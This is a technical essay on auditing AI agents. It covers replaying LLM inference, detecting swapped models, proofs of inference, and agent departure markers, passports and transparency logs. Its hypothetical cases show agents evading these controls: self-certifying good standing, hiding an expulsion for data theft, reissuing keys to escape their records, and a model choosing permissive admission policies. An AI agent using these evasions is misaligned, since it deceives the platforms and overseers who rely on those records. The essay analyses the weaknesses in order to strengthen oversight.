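Tracing makes extra work for both hosts and owners. Hosts have to store a trace for every visit, and in NIST's guidance, Jansen and Karygiannis name the size and number of these logs as the most obvious drawback. To check the traces, the owner has to repeat every visit in order. Suen remarks that an owner who is often suspicious might as well have run the whole agent at home. Some cheating will be missed if the owner is rarely suspicious, and even when a check finds cheating, honest hosts further along have already run the altered agent.

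Jansen and Karygiannis also mention a problem with agents that have several threads, or parts that run at the same time. The result can depend on which thread reaches a variable first, and a list of statements and inputs may not show that order. Hosts that rearrange code for speed cause a similar problem, because the statements they execute no longer match the original program. Leaving out the statement numbers helps with this. Vigna suggested doing so to make tracing faster, and Hohl argues that the numbers add no security anyway, since a cheating host can write down a correct list, so only the inputs and the final state matter.

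Hohl's own protocol makes the next host rerun each visit as soon as the agent arrives, even if no one is suspicious. This roughly doubles the computation needed to run the agent. The protocol also fails if two neighbouring hosts collude, and it shows each airline the data its competitor supplied. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a University of Southampton thesis, instead treats the agent as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs.

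### Why a language model may not repeat itself

The harness of a modern AI agent is ordinary software, so Vigna's method works on it much as it did on the price comparison. The call to the model is harder to check. An operator can record the model's reply as an outside input, like an airline's price. The auditor can then replay the harness, but has to trust whoever ran the model, who could have lied about the input as C did. To check the reply, the auditor has to run the model again and get the same text.

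A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, partly by design. The model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one using random numbers. If the log records the seed for those numbers, a rerun can use the same ones. But replies can vary even when the software always picks the token with the highest score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs.

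The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) keep more digits but have the same problem, and they split long sums into groups. The grouping depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. A slightly different sum can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then change.

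In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab traces nondeterminism in LLM inference mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a common explanation, the unpredictable order in which the GPU's parallel threads finish, is mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits 1,000 times in a row.

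This helps auditors, because an operator can record the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software reproduced its results to the last bit once five things were fixed: the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the operator split the model across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

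Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has treaties between rival nations in mind, also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. An auditor therefore doesn't need the same hardware, at least for NVIDIA chips and models of this type. Cankaya has not yet extended the program to mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

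Rounding errors give some evidence about where a model ran. Different GPU models produce different errors, so the errors can expose a false claim about the hardware. But two GPUs of the same model give identical results, so the errors cannot identify a particular machine or its owner.

Another approach is to make the server's output repeatable from the start. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that fixes how the software groups its sums. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the fixed mode always produced one. The fixed mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster versions of the software, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. *LLM-42* (2026) avoids slowing every step by generating text at full speed, checking it afterwards and going back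 when a token does not match.

### Checking which model wrote the text

Checking a run does not always require repeating it exactly. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper version of a model, such as one with weights rounded to 4 bits. The checker runs the genuine model over the provider's text with the same seed and sees which token the model would have picked at each point. With honest providers, over 98% of tokens match, and where they differ, the provider's token is usually a close second. The test adds up how far the provider's tokens fall short of the checker's.

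With 300 tokens, this separated 4-bit models from honestly served ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one model, the standard test could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness when the honest providers used a mixture of GPUs. The provider does no extra work, and the checker needs only one pass over each text.

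These figures suit a customer who buys millions of tokens. They are less useful to an auditor with one disputed action, which may be a tool call of a few dozen tokens. A slightly altered model often picks the same token as the genuine one more than 95% of the time, so a short text may contain no evidence of the change. A more sensitive test by Karvonen and colleagues compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens. But a provider could pass it by writing any text and running the right model over it, so the test can't show that the model wrote the text, only that it could have processed it.

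Random checks have a similar limit. If a provider falsifies a fraction p of its records and an auditor reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 reruns would have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that falsifies one record in a thousand. For a large model, these reruns would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least ten times as many if they also imitated GPU rounding. An agent's owner who wants to check a particular booking has to rerun that booking.

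All these reruns require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. A customer can still compare samples of text statistically. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real change, using about ten samples per prompt. For a closed model, however, the customer can only compare the service's current output with its past output, which reveals a change but not which model is running.

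### Proofs instead of reruns

Yee had suggested in 1997 that a host could supply a short mathematical proof that it ran an agent correctly. Hohl dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew an efficient way to construct the proofs. Such proofs now exist for language models and can keep the weights secret, but they are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters, using the zkLLM system. The paper's own method is close to Vigna's. The provider commits to a trace of the model's internal values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and later reveals a few values that the checker picks. This method is much faster because it gives up the full cryptographic guarantee.

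In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an inference took about 13.9 hours, even though the system proved only five of 163 parts. Nearly all of that time was spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. Many proof systems need whole-number arithmetic because, as *Sable* (2026) explains, ordinary inference with rounding is not an exact function of the model and the prompt. The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one commercial servers perform.

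*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves random samples of the ordinary computation. A proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a GPU, and proofs of this kind take about 10 milliseconds to check. Part of the argument for secrecy is still unresolved. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be tolerable for someone checking that they got the model they paid for, but a single changed token can turn an agent's order for two seats into an order for 100. Lowering the limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still lets a provider change far more than one token in most replies.

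Song states that a valid proof of this type shows that the provider has a correct trace, but not which GPU did the work. To establish location, an operator would still need movement records or attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

### What a rerun can establish about an AI agent

Suppose an agent has ordered 100 seats instead of two, and its operator has kept the prompts, the tool results, the seeds, the model's weights and the five facts on Cankaya's list. The auditor reruns the model at the step where the agent placed the order. If the text matches exactly, the model produced the order from those inputs, and nobody replaced its reply. If the number 100 was already in the prompt, the auditor can search the earlier steps for where it came from.

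That search may end at a tool result, and a rerun cannot show whether the result was true. Song says the proofs do not cover the truth of tool outputs. An airline's server that told the agent "minimum order: 100 seats" could have invented that figure, as host C invented its price. Providers of closed models may also add hidden instructions to the prompt, in which case the operator cannot record all the inputs.

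The agent's reasons are even harder to establish. Rerunning the price comparison also explains its choice, because line 2 shows that one price was lower than another. A language model has no such line. A rerun repeats billions of multiplications and produces the same order, along with any reasoning the model wrote out before it. The match proves that the model wrote that reasoning, but the reasoning may not have led to the order. The auditor can learn a little more by changing one input, such as the fare, and rerunning the model with the same seed. If the order changes, it depended on the fare, at least in that case.

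## The Passage Protocol: departure and arrival markers for AI agents

Designers in the 1990s asked hosts to sign an agent's path because an agent could not keep a private key safe on somebody else's machine. The Passage Protocol, an open-source project published by the developer Warren Koch in March 2026, has the agent do much of the signing instead. Its EXIT software creates a signed marker when an agent leaves a platform, and its ENTRY software creates another when the next platform admits the agent.

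Koch argues that agents currently leave platforms without a record that others can check. After an incident, investigators cannot tell whether the agent left by choice, fled an emergency or was banned. Insurers have no history to use in pricing the risk, and a company whose agent carries personal data across borders cannot show how it handled the data in transit. Koch compares this to shipping, where a simple delivery needs little paperwork but a supply chain with twelve hand-offs needs bills of lading.

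The guide to *cellar-door-exit*, the Passage Protocol's core library, also gives a commercial motive for these markers. An agent may work well on one platform for months, but it starts with no track record on the next and cannot prove that the first platform didn't dismiss it.

Koch submitted the protocol to the AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST in March 2026, which does not mean that NIST has approved it. At that point it had 1,401 automated tests, no users and no formal security audit. There are few signs of adoption since then. In April, Ecosyste.ms' *npmjs.org "exit-protocol" keyword* listed six of the project's packages. It showed no GitHub stars for the packages that had a star count, and monthly downloads of 17 and 185 for the two that had download figures. In June, PyPI, the main index of Python software, still listed the project's latest Python release as 13 March. In August,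 the page for Passage Protocol's *@cellar-door/mcp-server*, which lets AI assistants make and check markers, listed one maintainer and still carried a warning that the software was unaudited.

### The EXIT marker, field by field

An EXIT marker has seven compulsory fields and takes up about 335 bytes before signing, slightly more than two text messages. If the agent in the A, B, C example leaves A at 09:20, its marker might look like this:

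| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| id | hash of the marker's content | urn:exit:a1b2c3... |
| subject | the agent that is leaving | did:key:z6Mk... |
| origin | the platform it is leaving | did:web:a.example |
| timestamp | date and time of departure | 09:20 UTC |
| exitType | kind of departure | voluntary |
| status | how things stood at departure | good_standing |
| proof | signature | the agent's signature |

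The subject is a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that anyone can create without registering it. A name that starts with "did:key" contains the agent's public key, so a checker can read the key straight from the marker. The exit type can also be "forced", "emergency" or one of five other values. The status can be "good_standing", "disputed" or "unverified".

Passage Protocol's *exit-door*, the Python version, writes the fields in a standard text format before hashing and signing them. It also uses a fixed prefix, "exit-marker-v1.2:", which makes it harder to pass off a signature the agent made for another purpose as a departure marker.

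The compulsory fields omit three items from the minimal movement record: the next host, the hash of the agent's code and state, and the hash of the previous record. Optional modules supply some of these. The lineage module links an agent to its predecessors and successors when it migrates. The state snapshot module adds a hash of the agent's state at departure, but never the state itself, so an auditor must get a copy elsewhere. Other modules hold evidence about disputes, lists of assets and debts, a written explanation, and references to blockchain entries.

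To correct a signed marker, someone signs a separate amendment that gives a reason, such as "Incorrect status", or signs a separate revocation, for example because the marker was fraudulent. The checker's software looks for amendments and revocations at the marker's own web address, then at a standard address on a website, and finally in its local files, and combines any it finds with the original. Revoking a marker does not undo the departure, and an agent that comes back needs a new arrival marker.

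### Three ways to leave

In the cooperative procedure, the agent announces that it plans to leave, the software records a snapshot, and the departure stays open for a while before it becomes final. The documentation doesn't explain what happens during this period, but presumably this is when the platform can raise a dispute. Both the agent and the platform sign.

The unilateral procedure skips the open stage, and only the agent signs. Koch intends it for platforms that refuse to co-operate.

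The emergency procedure goes straight to the final marker. Koch does not say who signs, but the platform would have little chance to take part in a single immediate step. The procedure also omits the snapshot, so an investigator would know least about the agent's state after an emergency, when that information would be most useful.

The core guide describes the marker as a vehicle history report for AI agents, "Except the agent signs it, not the dealer." The protocol deliberately makes a platform's consent optional.

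### Getting in

On arrival, the agent shows its EXIT marker to the new platform. Under the procedure in Passage Protocol's *cellar-door-entry*, the platform verifies the marker, applies its admission policy, and signs an arrival marker containing the EXIT marker's id. It then records the EXIT marker as used, so that nobody can use it there again. The software also checks that the two markers name the same agent and origin, and that the arrival is later than the departure.

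A platform can write its own policy or choose a ready-made one, such as these:

| Policy | Whom it admits |
|---|---|
| OPEN_DOOR | agents with any validly signed departure |
| STRICT | agents that left voluntarily within the last 24 hours, with the lineage and snapshot modules |
| EMERGENCY_ONLY | agents with an emergency departure |
| CAUTIOUS | agents with a verified departure, on probation if only the agent signed it |
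| REQUIRE_MUTUAL | agents whose marker has a second signature |
| REQUIRE_MUTUAL_WITH_ONRAMP | the same, plus newcomers without a marker |

Probation might mean 30 days with limited storage and no permission to change data through the platform's interface. For newcomers, the platform can "mint" an arrival record that needs no previous departure. The platform may ask for a justification, but the example in the documentation is just the phrase "Platform bootstrap".

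The STRICT policy is weaker than its name suggests, because the agent itself fills in the exit type, the time and both modules, and no signature is required from the platform the agent left. The policy also excludes emergency departures, so an agent leaving a failed platform has a reason to record its departure as voluntary.

Having a language model operate the software creates a further risk. The assistant package gives the model tools to make and judge markers, and the model can choose the most permissive policy for an arrival. Passage Protocol warns about this and tells platforms to set the policy on the server, where the model cannot override it.

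### From A to C after A has closed

Suppose the agent keeps one key, K, throughout the trip. A could mint a record for the launch at 09:00. The two hops then produce four markers:

| Marker | Time | Signer | Main statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT 1 | 09:20 | agent, and A if it co-operates | K left A |
| ENTRY 1 | 09:21 | B | K arrived at B with EXIT 1 |
| EXIT 2 | 10:05 | agent, and B if it co-operates | K left B |
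| ENTRY 2 | 10:06 | C | K arrived at C with EXIT 2 |

An EXIT marker from C at 11:30 could replace the termination record, but it would show only that the agent had left C, so the agent might still be running elsewhere.

By the time the agent reaches C, A has gone out of business and taken down its website. C can still recompute the hash in EXIT 1, read the public key from the subject field and verify the agent's signature, all offline. It can do the same for EXIT 2. If the agent also brought ENTRY 1, C can confirm that it contains the id of EXIT 1 and that the times are in order.

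If only the agent signed EXIT 1, C knows only that the holder of K claims to have left A at 09:20. Anyone can make that claim, because the software never has to contact A. In a sample conversation in Passage Protocol's *@cellar-door/eliza*, a user asks for a marker "for leaving Twitter", and the agent produces one with Twitter as the origin. ENTRY 1 is stronger evidence because it comes from B, but B can vouch only for the agent's arrival at B. Its information about A comes from EXIT 1.

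A's signature on EXIT 1 would help a great deal, provided C can check it. If A's identifier starts with "did:web", the key is normally fetched from the platform's website, which no longer exists. C therefore needs a copy of the key from before the closure and a reason to trust it. The agent's signature remains verifiable offline for years, as Koch promises, but a platform's did:web signature does so only if the checker has such a copy.

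C may also miss an amendment or revocation. If it stays offline, it sees only those in its local files, and any corrections A published on its website disappeared with the site.

### What "good standing" means

When the agent signs alone, "good standing" is the agent's own description of itself, and the platform may disagree. In the core guide's quick-start example, the programmer supplies only a platform name, and the sample output is a marker with the exit type "voluntary" and the status "good_standing".

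A platform that has expelled an agent can't make it sign "forced" or "disputed". The platform can publish its own account, but the next platform has to know where to look and whose amendments to accept. The documentation's example amendment uses a private key without specifying whose. If only the agent's key is accepted, the platform can't correct the marker, but if any platform's key is accepted, a malicious platform could smear agents it has never hosted.

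The cooperative procedure is better because A has to sign the status. However, A might agree to "good standing" just to get rid of a troublesome agent, much as an employer may agree to a bland reference. The second signature is also worthless if the agent's operator owns the platform.

A checker also has to identify who made the second signature. In one of the Passage Protocol examples for ENTRY, the admitting platform supplies its own key and gets back the agent's EXIT marker with a counter-signature. Because that signature comes from the platform the agent has just joined, it can show that this platform received the marker, but not that the previous platform agreed with it.

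Publishing the marker on a blockchain doesn't solve the problem either. Passage Protocol's *@cellar-door/eas* can publish one for about $0.002 on the cheapest networks, and its fullest format has a field for whether the agent vouched for itself. But the default format includes only a hash and a link, to keep personal data off the blockchain. Anyone can create an entry, so according to the documentation, readers should accept entries only from parties they already trust.

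The agent's own signature also raises the old problem of carrying a key onto somebody else's machine, because the agent has to use K while running at B. The library can avoid this by using a remote key service that never releases the key, but then whoever controls the account, usually the operator, is the real signer.

### Leaving out a bad stay

Suppose B catches the agent stealing customer data and expels it. The agent goes on to C and shows only EXIT 1, from A. The signature is valid, and nothing in the marker refers to B. In the six-record log, A signed a departure to B, so C could have noticed that the arrival at B was missing. EXIT markers do not have to name a destination, so the omission leaves no visible gap, which makes it worse than ordinary truncation.

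Two of the protocol's checks can fail to prevent this. A policy with a 24-hour limit would reject EXIT 1 if the agent had spent a week at B, but an agent that signs alone also sets the time, so it can make a new marker for its departure from A, dated this morning. Each EXIT marker is also good for only one arrival, and the agent has already used EXIT 1 to enter B. But C could detect this reuse only if B and C shared their list of used markers, and a new marker would have a different id anyway. Without a shared list, two clones could also enter two platforms with one marker.

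The lineage module would help if platforms required it and the earlier platforms signed it. If the agent fills it in alone, the agent decides which parts of its history to link.

### Returning under a new name

The agent could also discard K, make a new key and apply to B again as a newcomer. B would still have a valid record of what the agent did under K, but nobody would be using K any more. Stronger signatures or a more durable log would make that record harder to forge or delete, but not easier to connect to the new key. The same is true of every record of bad conduct that refers to an identity its owner can easily replace.

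The library's quick-start function, quickExit(), creates a new key for every call and discards it afterwards. If the agent used it for both hops, EXIT 1 and EXIT 2 would have different subjects. Each pair of EXIT and ENTRY markers would still pass the continuity check, because the ENTRY marker copies its subject from the EXIT marker, but nothing in the compulsory fields would show that the same agent had made both hops. Passage Protocol warns that the function is suitable only for testing and demonstrations. Programmers can create a lasting key instead, but the software cannot make an agent keep using it.

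*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models this problem with players who can misbehave without harming their reputations because they can easily take new names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players who have already earned a good reputation.

Dues deter cheating when starting again costs an agent more than it gains by cheating. Suppose an agent can make $50 by cheating once, after which the platform expels it. An established agent earns $10 per job and a newcomer earns $4, so every job as a newcomer costs the agent $6. If the lower rate lasts for eight jobs, starting again costs $48 and cheating still pays. If it lasts for nine, starting again costs $54 and cheating no longer pays, but every honest newcomer also loses $54.

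Friedman and Resnick proved that this waste is largely unavoidable as long as players can change their names. In their model, many players meet repeatedly at random and occasionally make mistakes, and no stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation than dues do. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides about their paper, describes the alternatives. Trusting newcomers until they misbehave rewards people for misbehaving and then changing names. Forbidding anonymity reduces privacy, and some communities could not function without anonymity.

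AI agents probably make the problem worse, since an operator can generate thousands of keys with a short program. One tool in the assistant package lets the model itself generate a new identity on request.

A good record is different because the agent has a reason to keep it. C can reasonably give some weight to a long history under one key if platforms C trusts have signed it. Even then, the history belongs to whoever holds the key, and an operator could sell the key or give it to a different program.

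### Koch's design choices and their cost

In Koch's design, no platform can block an agent from leaving. EXIT works "with zero cooperation from the origin", and a dispute can change a departure's status but never prevent it. This matters because if only platforms could issue markers, a platform could keep an agent by refusing to sign, or punish the agent's operator for moving to a competitor. A platform that had crashed or closed could not sign at all.

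The drawback is that an agent that left a hostile platform and an agent that a careful platform expelled can produce identical markers, so C cannot tell them apart. The rule is reasonable protection for agents and their operators, but C should treat a marker signed only by the agent as an unverified claim, and should not give the agent extra rights because of it.

The admission policies partly reflect this. CAUTIOUS puts agents with self-signed markers on probation, which is a form of dues. REQUIRE_MUTUAL requires a second signature, but it would shut out nearly every agent until many platforms had adopted the protocol. The version with an on-ramp avoids that by also admitting newcomers, but an expelled agent can return as a newcomer by using a new key. The on-ramp's safety depends on how tightly it restricts newcomers and for how long.

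Koch leaves the rest to three layers for reputation, insurance and governance, which would sit on top of EXIT but are so far only planned. A reputation score calculated from markers would have the same gaps as the markers, because the agent chooses which ones to show. Insurance is more promising, because new identities would no longer be free if an operator had to deposit money for each one and lost it when the agent misbehaved. An insurer that knew the operator's legal name could also refuse to cover its next agent. But the seven fields include neither a deposit nor a legal identity.

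### A work history from the platform's logs

*ATEP* (Stone, 2026) takes the opposite approach and has the platform write the agent's record. Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI submitted the Agent Trust and Execution Passport to the IETF as an individual draft, and its latest version dates from September 2026. The platform counts an agent's sessions in its own append-only logs, calculates their success rate and lists the websites where the agent has worked. The platform then signs the result, and ideally the agent signs it too. A sample passport in the March draft shows 127 sessions, 119 successful and eight failed.

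The passport summarizes an agent's work but does not record when the agent left one platform or where it went next. Unlike a self-signed EXIT marker, it prevents the agent from quietly dropping eight failures from a platform's total. The agent can still decline to show the passport or start again under a new identity.

The issuing platform can also inflate the figures. Stone says that append-only logs prevent this, but the receiving platform gets only the totals and has to trust that the issuer kept the logs append-only. The draft says that imported figures should be advisory and suggests that a new platform might require five sessions of its own first.

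The March version had a more basic flaw. It used HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make and check a code, but called for other platforms to check the code against the issuer's "published key". Anyone with that key could have forged passports. The September version uses true digital signatures instead.

Passports also place agents in trust tiers that work somewhat like dues. By default, a new agent may only read web pages. It can click and type after ten sessions, log in to sites after 50 if it has a signing key, and make payments after 200 if it also passes a manual review. But failed sessions count towards these thresholds, and an agent never loses a tier automatically, however badly it performs. At the sample passport's average of 38 cents per session, 50 sessions cost $19, which is not much of an obstacle for an operator who wants to replace an expelled agent. The manual review for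 payments is a bigger obstacle if the reviewer finds out who the operator is.

*The Agent Record* (2026), an August IETF draft from the 1F916 Protocol Project, states that no deployed standard lets an outsider verify an agent's continuous identity or claimed history without trusting its operator or platform. Relying on a Passage marker with one signature means trusting the agent and whoever controls its key, while relying on an ATEP passport means trusting the platform that kept the logs.

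## Public logs of an agent's creation, changes and revocation

Outsiders need to trust a platform less if it publishes its log in a form they can check. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026), Chris Hood of the company Nomotic proposes such a log for AI agents. AGTP is a proposed network protocol for agents, and its log is called AGTP-LOG for short. A platform would use the log to record each agent's creation, later changes in its status, and its revocation. The log is append-only, so the platform can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

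AGTP-LOG is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which does not have the status of a standard. The May 2026 version was still the latest in late August and was due to expire on 27 November unless Hood renewed it.

### What the platform signs

When a platform activates an agent, it writes and signs a permanent document called the Agent Genesis. The 256-bit hash of this document is the agent's identifier, so nobody can alter the document without changing the identifier. The agent sends the identifier with every request, and a service can use it to check the agent's entries in the log.

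Every log has to accept five kinds of entry:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| genesis issued | the platform has created the agent's identity |
| suspended | the agent is temporarily out of use |
| reinstated | a suspended agent is active again |
| deprecated | the platform is phasing the agent out |
| genesis revoked | the platform has retired the identity |

All but the first of the five kinds of entry also give a reason, the old status and the new status. None of the five records a departure or an arrival, and no field names a host. For the agent that went from A to B to C, the log might therefore show only a creation and a revocation. Developers can define further kinds of entry, so a later specification could add movements. But only the platform that keeps the log may submit entries, so B would have to report the agent's arrival to the platform and rely on the platform to submit it.

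A revocation also doesn't show that the agent has stopped running, as a termination record is meant to. Services that check the log can refuse a revoked agent, but the program can go on using services that don't check it.

Hood's main argument for the design is that an agent cannot forge, alter or omit its own records, because it does not have the platform's key. This is an advantage over a self-signed Passage marker, but it does not protect against the platform. A company that runs its own platform for its own agents would still be writing its own record. Hood accepts that a dishonest or hacked platform could sign an identity for an agent that does not exist, refuse to enter valid statements, backdate entries, or show different logs to different readers.

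The draft also contains what looks like a mistake. The platform has to put the finished Agent Genesis into the log entry, but it also has to put the log's proof of that entry into the Agent Genesis before finishing it. Each step needs the result of the other, so no platform could follow both rules as written. Leaving the proof out of the part of the Agent Genesis that the platform hashes would solve this.

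### A tree over eight records

AGTP-LOG stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a reader check one entry without downloading the rest. Suppose that a log does accept movement records, and that the agent in the six-record example goes on from C to a fourth host, D, and ends there. The log then has eight records:

1. launch at A
2. departure from A
3. arrival at B
4. departure from B
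5. arrival at C
6. departure from C
7. arrival at D
8. termination at D

The log keeper hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
                     root
             /                 \
          h1-4                 h5-8
         /    \               /    \
      h1-2    h3-4         h5-6    h7-8
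      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h1-2 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, h1-4 is the hash of h1-2 and h3-4, and so on. The log keeper signs the root along with the time and the number of records, producing a signed tree head.

Suppose an auditor has a copy of record 5, the arrival at C, and wants to know whether it is in the log. The log keeper sends an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h6, h7-8 and h1-4. The auditor then calculates:

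- h5 = Hash( record 5 )
- h5-6 = Hash( h5, h6 )
- h5-8 = Hash( h5-6, h7-8 )
- root = Hash( h1-4, h5-8 )

If the last result matches the signed root, record 5 is in the log at that position. An altered record would produce a different root. The auditor does not need to see the other seven records.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier visit. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six records. That older root was the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. To connect it to the new root, the log keeper sends h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8, and the auditor calculates both:

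- root of six records = Hash( h1-4, h5-6 )
- root of eight records = Hash( h1-4, Hash( h5-6, h7-8 ) )

If the log keeper has altered record 3 since then, the old root depends on one value of h1-4 and the new root on another. No set of three hashes will produce both roots, so the auditor knows somebody has rewritten the log. The auditor would also detect the removal of records from the end of the log, because it would hold a signed tree head for more records than the log now has.

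These proofs stay small as the log grows. An inclusion proof for a log of n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more than that. For an inclusion proof, the limit is three hashes for eight records, 20 for a million and 27 for 80 million. Doubling the log raises the limit by only one hash.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach compared their tree with a hash chain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), using a log of 80 million events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes with the tree but might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, because the checker has to follow the chain through every record between that event and the latest hash.

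### What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

AGTP-LOG takes its tree structure from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. In a certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google then designed public logs where website owners could look for certificates they had never requested. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018.

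Google has used the logs to uncover serious misconduct. In September 2015 it found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had not authorised, issued by Symantec's subsidiary Thawte. Symantec said the certificate was for internal testing. After Google found more unauthorised certificates in the logs, Symantec disclosed a further 164 for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google eventually removed Symantec's certificates from Chrome's trusted list.

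A log is much less useful if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025. Its monitoring had missed them, partly because it did not cover certificates for IP addresses. An operator whose name appeared on a false Agent Genesis could miss it in the same way.

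The tree also exposes accidental corruption. In 2021 one flipped bit corrupted an entry in a log run by the authority DigiCert. The entries no longer matched the root that the log had already signed, so DigiCert had to close the log to new entries.

AGTP-LOG leaves out one of the older system's main protections. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to logs often run by other organisations, and Chrome requires evidence from at least two logs with different operators. In AGTP-LOG, the platform that issues an identity also runs the only log where that identity must appear.

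### Showing different logs to different readers

A log keeper can cheat without invalidating any proof by showing different people different versions of the log, which is called a split view. Suppose a platform has to revoke an agent for stealing data but wants a bank to go on accepting it. The platform shows everyone the same first seven entries, then makes two versions of entry 8. In the auditor's log, entry 8 revokes the agent, and in the bank's log, it creates a different agent. Each version has its own valid root, signature and inclusion proofs.

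The bank and the auditor can discover the split only by comparing their signed roots. If they hold two different roots for a log of eight entries, the platform cheated, and its signatures make that hard to deny. If the bank's version has since grown to nine entries, they can ask the platform for a consistency proof between the auditor's root and the bank's, which it will not be able to produce.

Most readers never meet, so a witness, an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed, makes the comparison for them. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old head to the new one, and signs the new head only if the proof is correct. If the bank and the auditor both require the same honest witness's signature, the platform cannot get them to accept conflicting versions of the log.

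Readers can also require signatures from several witnesses in case one is dishonest. If a reader requires k signatures from a list of n witnesses, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions of the log, so the platform needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With five signatures required out of seven, it would need three.

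Witnesses could also limit backdating by dating their signatures. A platform that revokes an agent on Friday can write Monday's date in the entry. But the tree head a witness signed on Tuesday will not cover that entry, so an auditor will know the platform added it later.

A monitor checks a log over time. In Certificate Transparency, monitors read the log entries and warn website owners about suspicious certificates. Hood's monitors collect only tree heads and consistency proofs, which are enough to detect a split view, but someone would still have to read the entries to find a false Agent Genesis.

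Hood only outlines both roles for now, and leaves to a later revision how readers choose witnesses, how witnesses publish their keys, what their signatures look like, how often monitors check a log, and where they report a split view. The current text specifies only that a platform may invite a witness. A dishonest platform could invite a friend, so a witness's signature is useful only if the reader has an independent reason to trust that witness.

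### Witnesses or a blockchain

A log keeper can instead publish its tree heads on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Everybody who reads the blockchain sees the same entries, so a split view is harder to hide. This is called anchoring, and it is cheap if the log keeper publishes only the roots. Passage Protocol quotes a price of $0.002 per entry. At that price, anchoring 80 million records separately would cost $160,000, while anchoring one root every hour would cost about $17.50 a year, however many records the tree contains.

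Publishing a root does not by itself rule out a split view, because the platform could publish both versions on the blockchain and tell the bank about one entry and the auditor about the other. *Catena*, a system that Alin Tomescu and Srinivas Devadas presented in 2017, prevents this on Bitcoin. The log keeper has to publish each new statement in a transaction that spends a coin from the previous statement's transaction. To create two versions, the log keeper would have to spend the same coin twice, which the Bitcoin network is designed to prevent.

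Catena's readers downloaded a short summary of every block instead of the whole blockchain, which was about 90 gigabytes at the time. The summaries totaled less than 35 megabytes and grow by roughly 4 megabytes a year. Each statement added about 600 bytes. An auditor can easily handle this much data, but it is a lot for a service that only wants to check one unfamiliar agent.

Waiting is a bigger problem, because Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and cautious users wait for several blocks before relying on a transaction. Witnesses can be much faster. In a 2016 test of a system called CoSi, Ewa Syta and colleagues had more than 8,000 witnesses co-sign a statement in under two seconds.

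Witnesses also check that each new tree head is consistent with the last one, whereas a blockchain accepts any root that the log keeper pays to publish. Readers of the blockchain still have to ask for a consistency proof to detect a bad root. A few independent witnesses are usually the better choice for agent logs, especially when a service has to learn quickly about a revocation. Witnesses need organisations willing to run them and readers who agree on whom to trust. Where no such organisations exist, a blockchain is a reasonable substitute. A log keeper can also publish a root there once a day as a backup, at almost no cost.

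### Numbered actions and missing ones

Neither witnesses nor a blockchain can show that a platform logged every event. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that it has stayed there. If a platform never logs a suspension, the tree is still valid, and every witness will sign it because witnesses compare versions of the log with each other, not with what happened.

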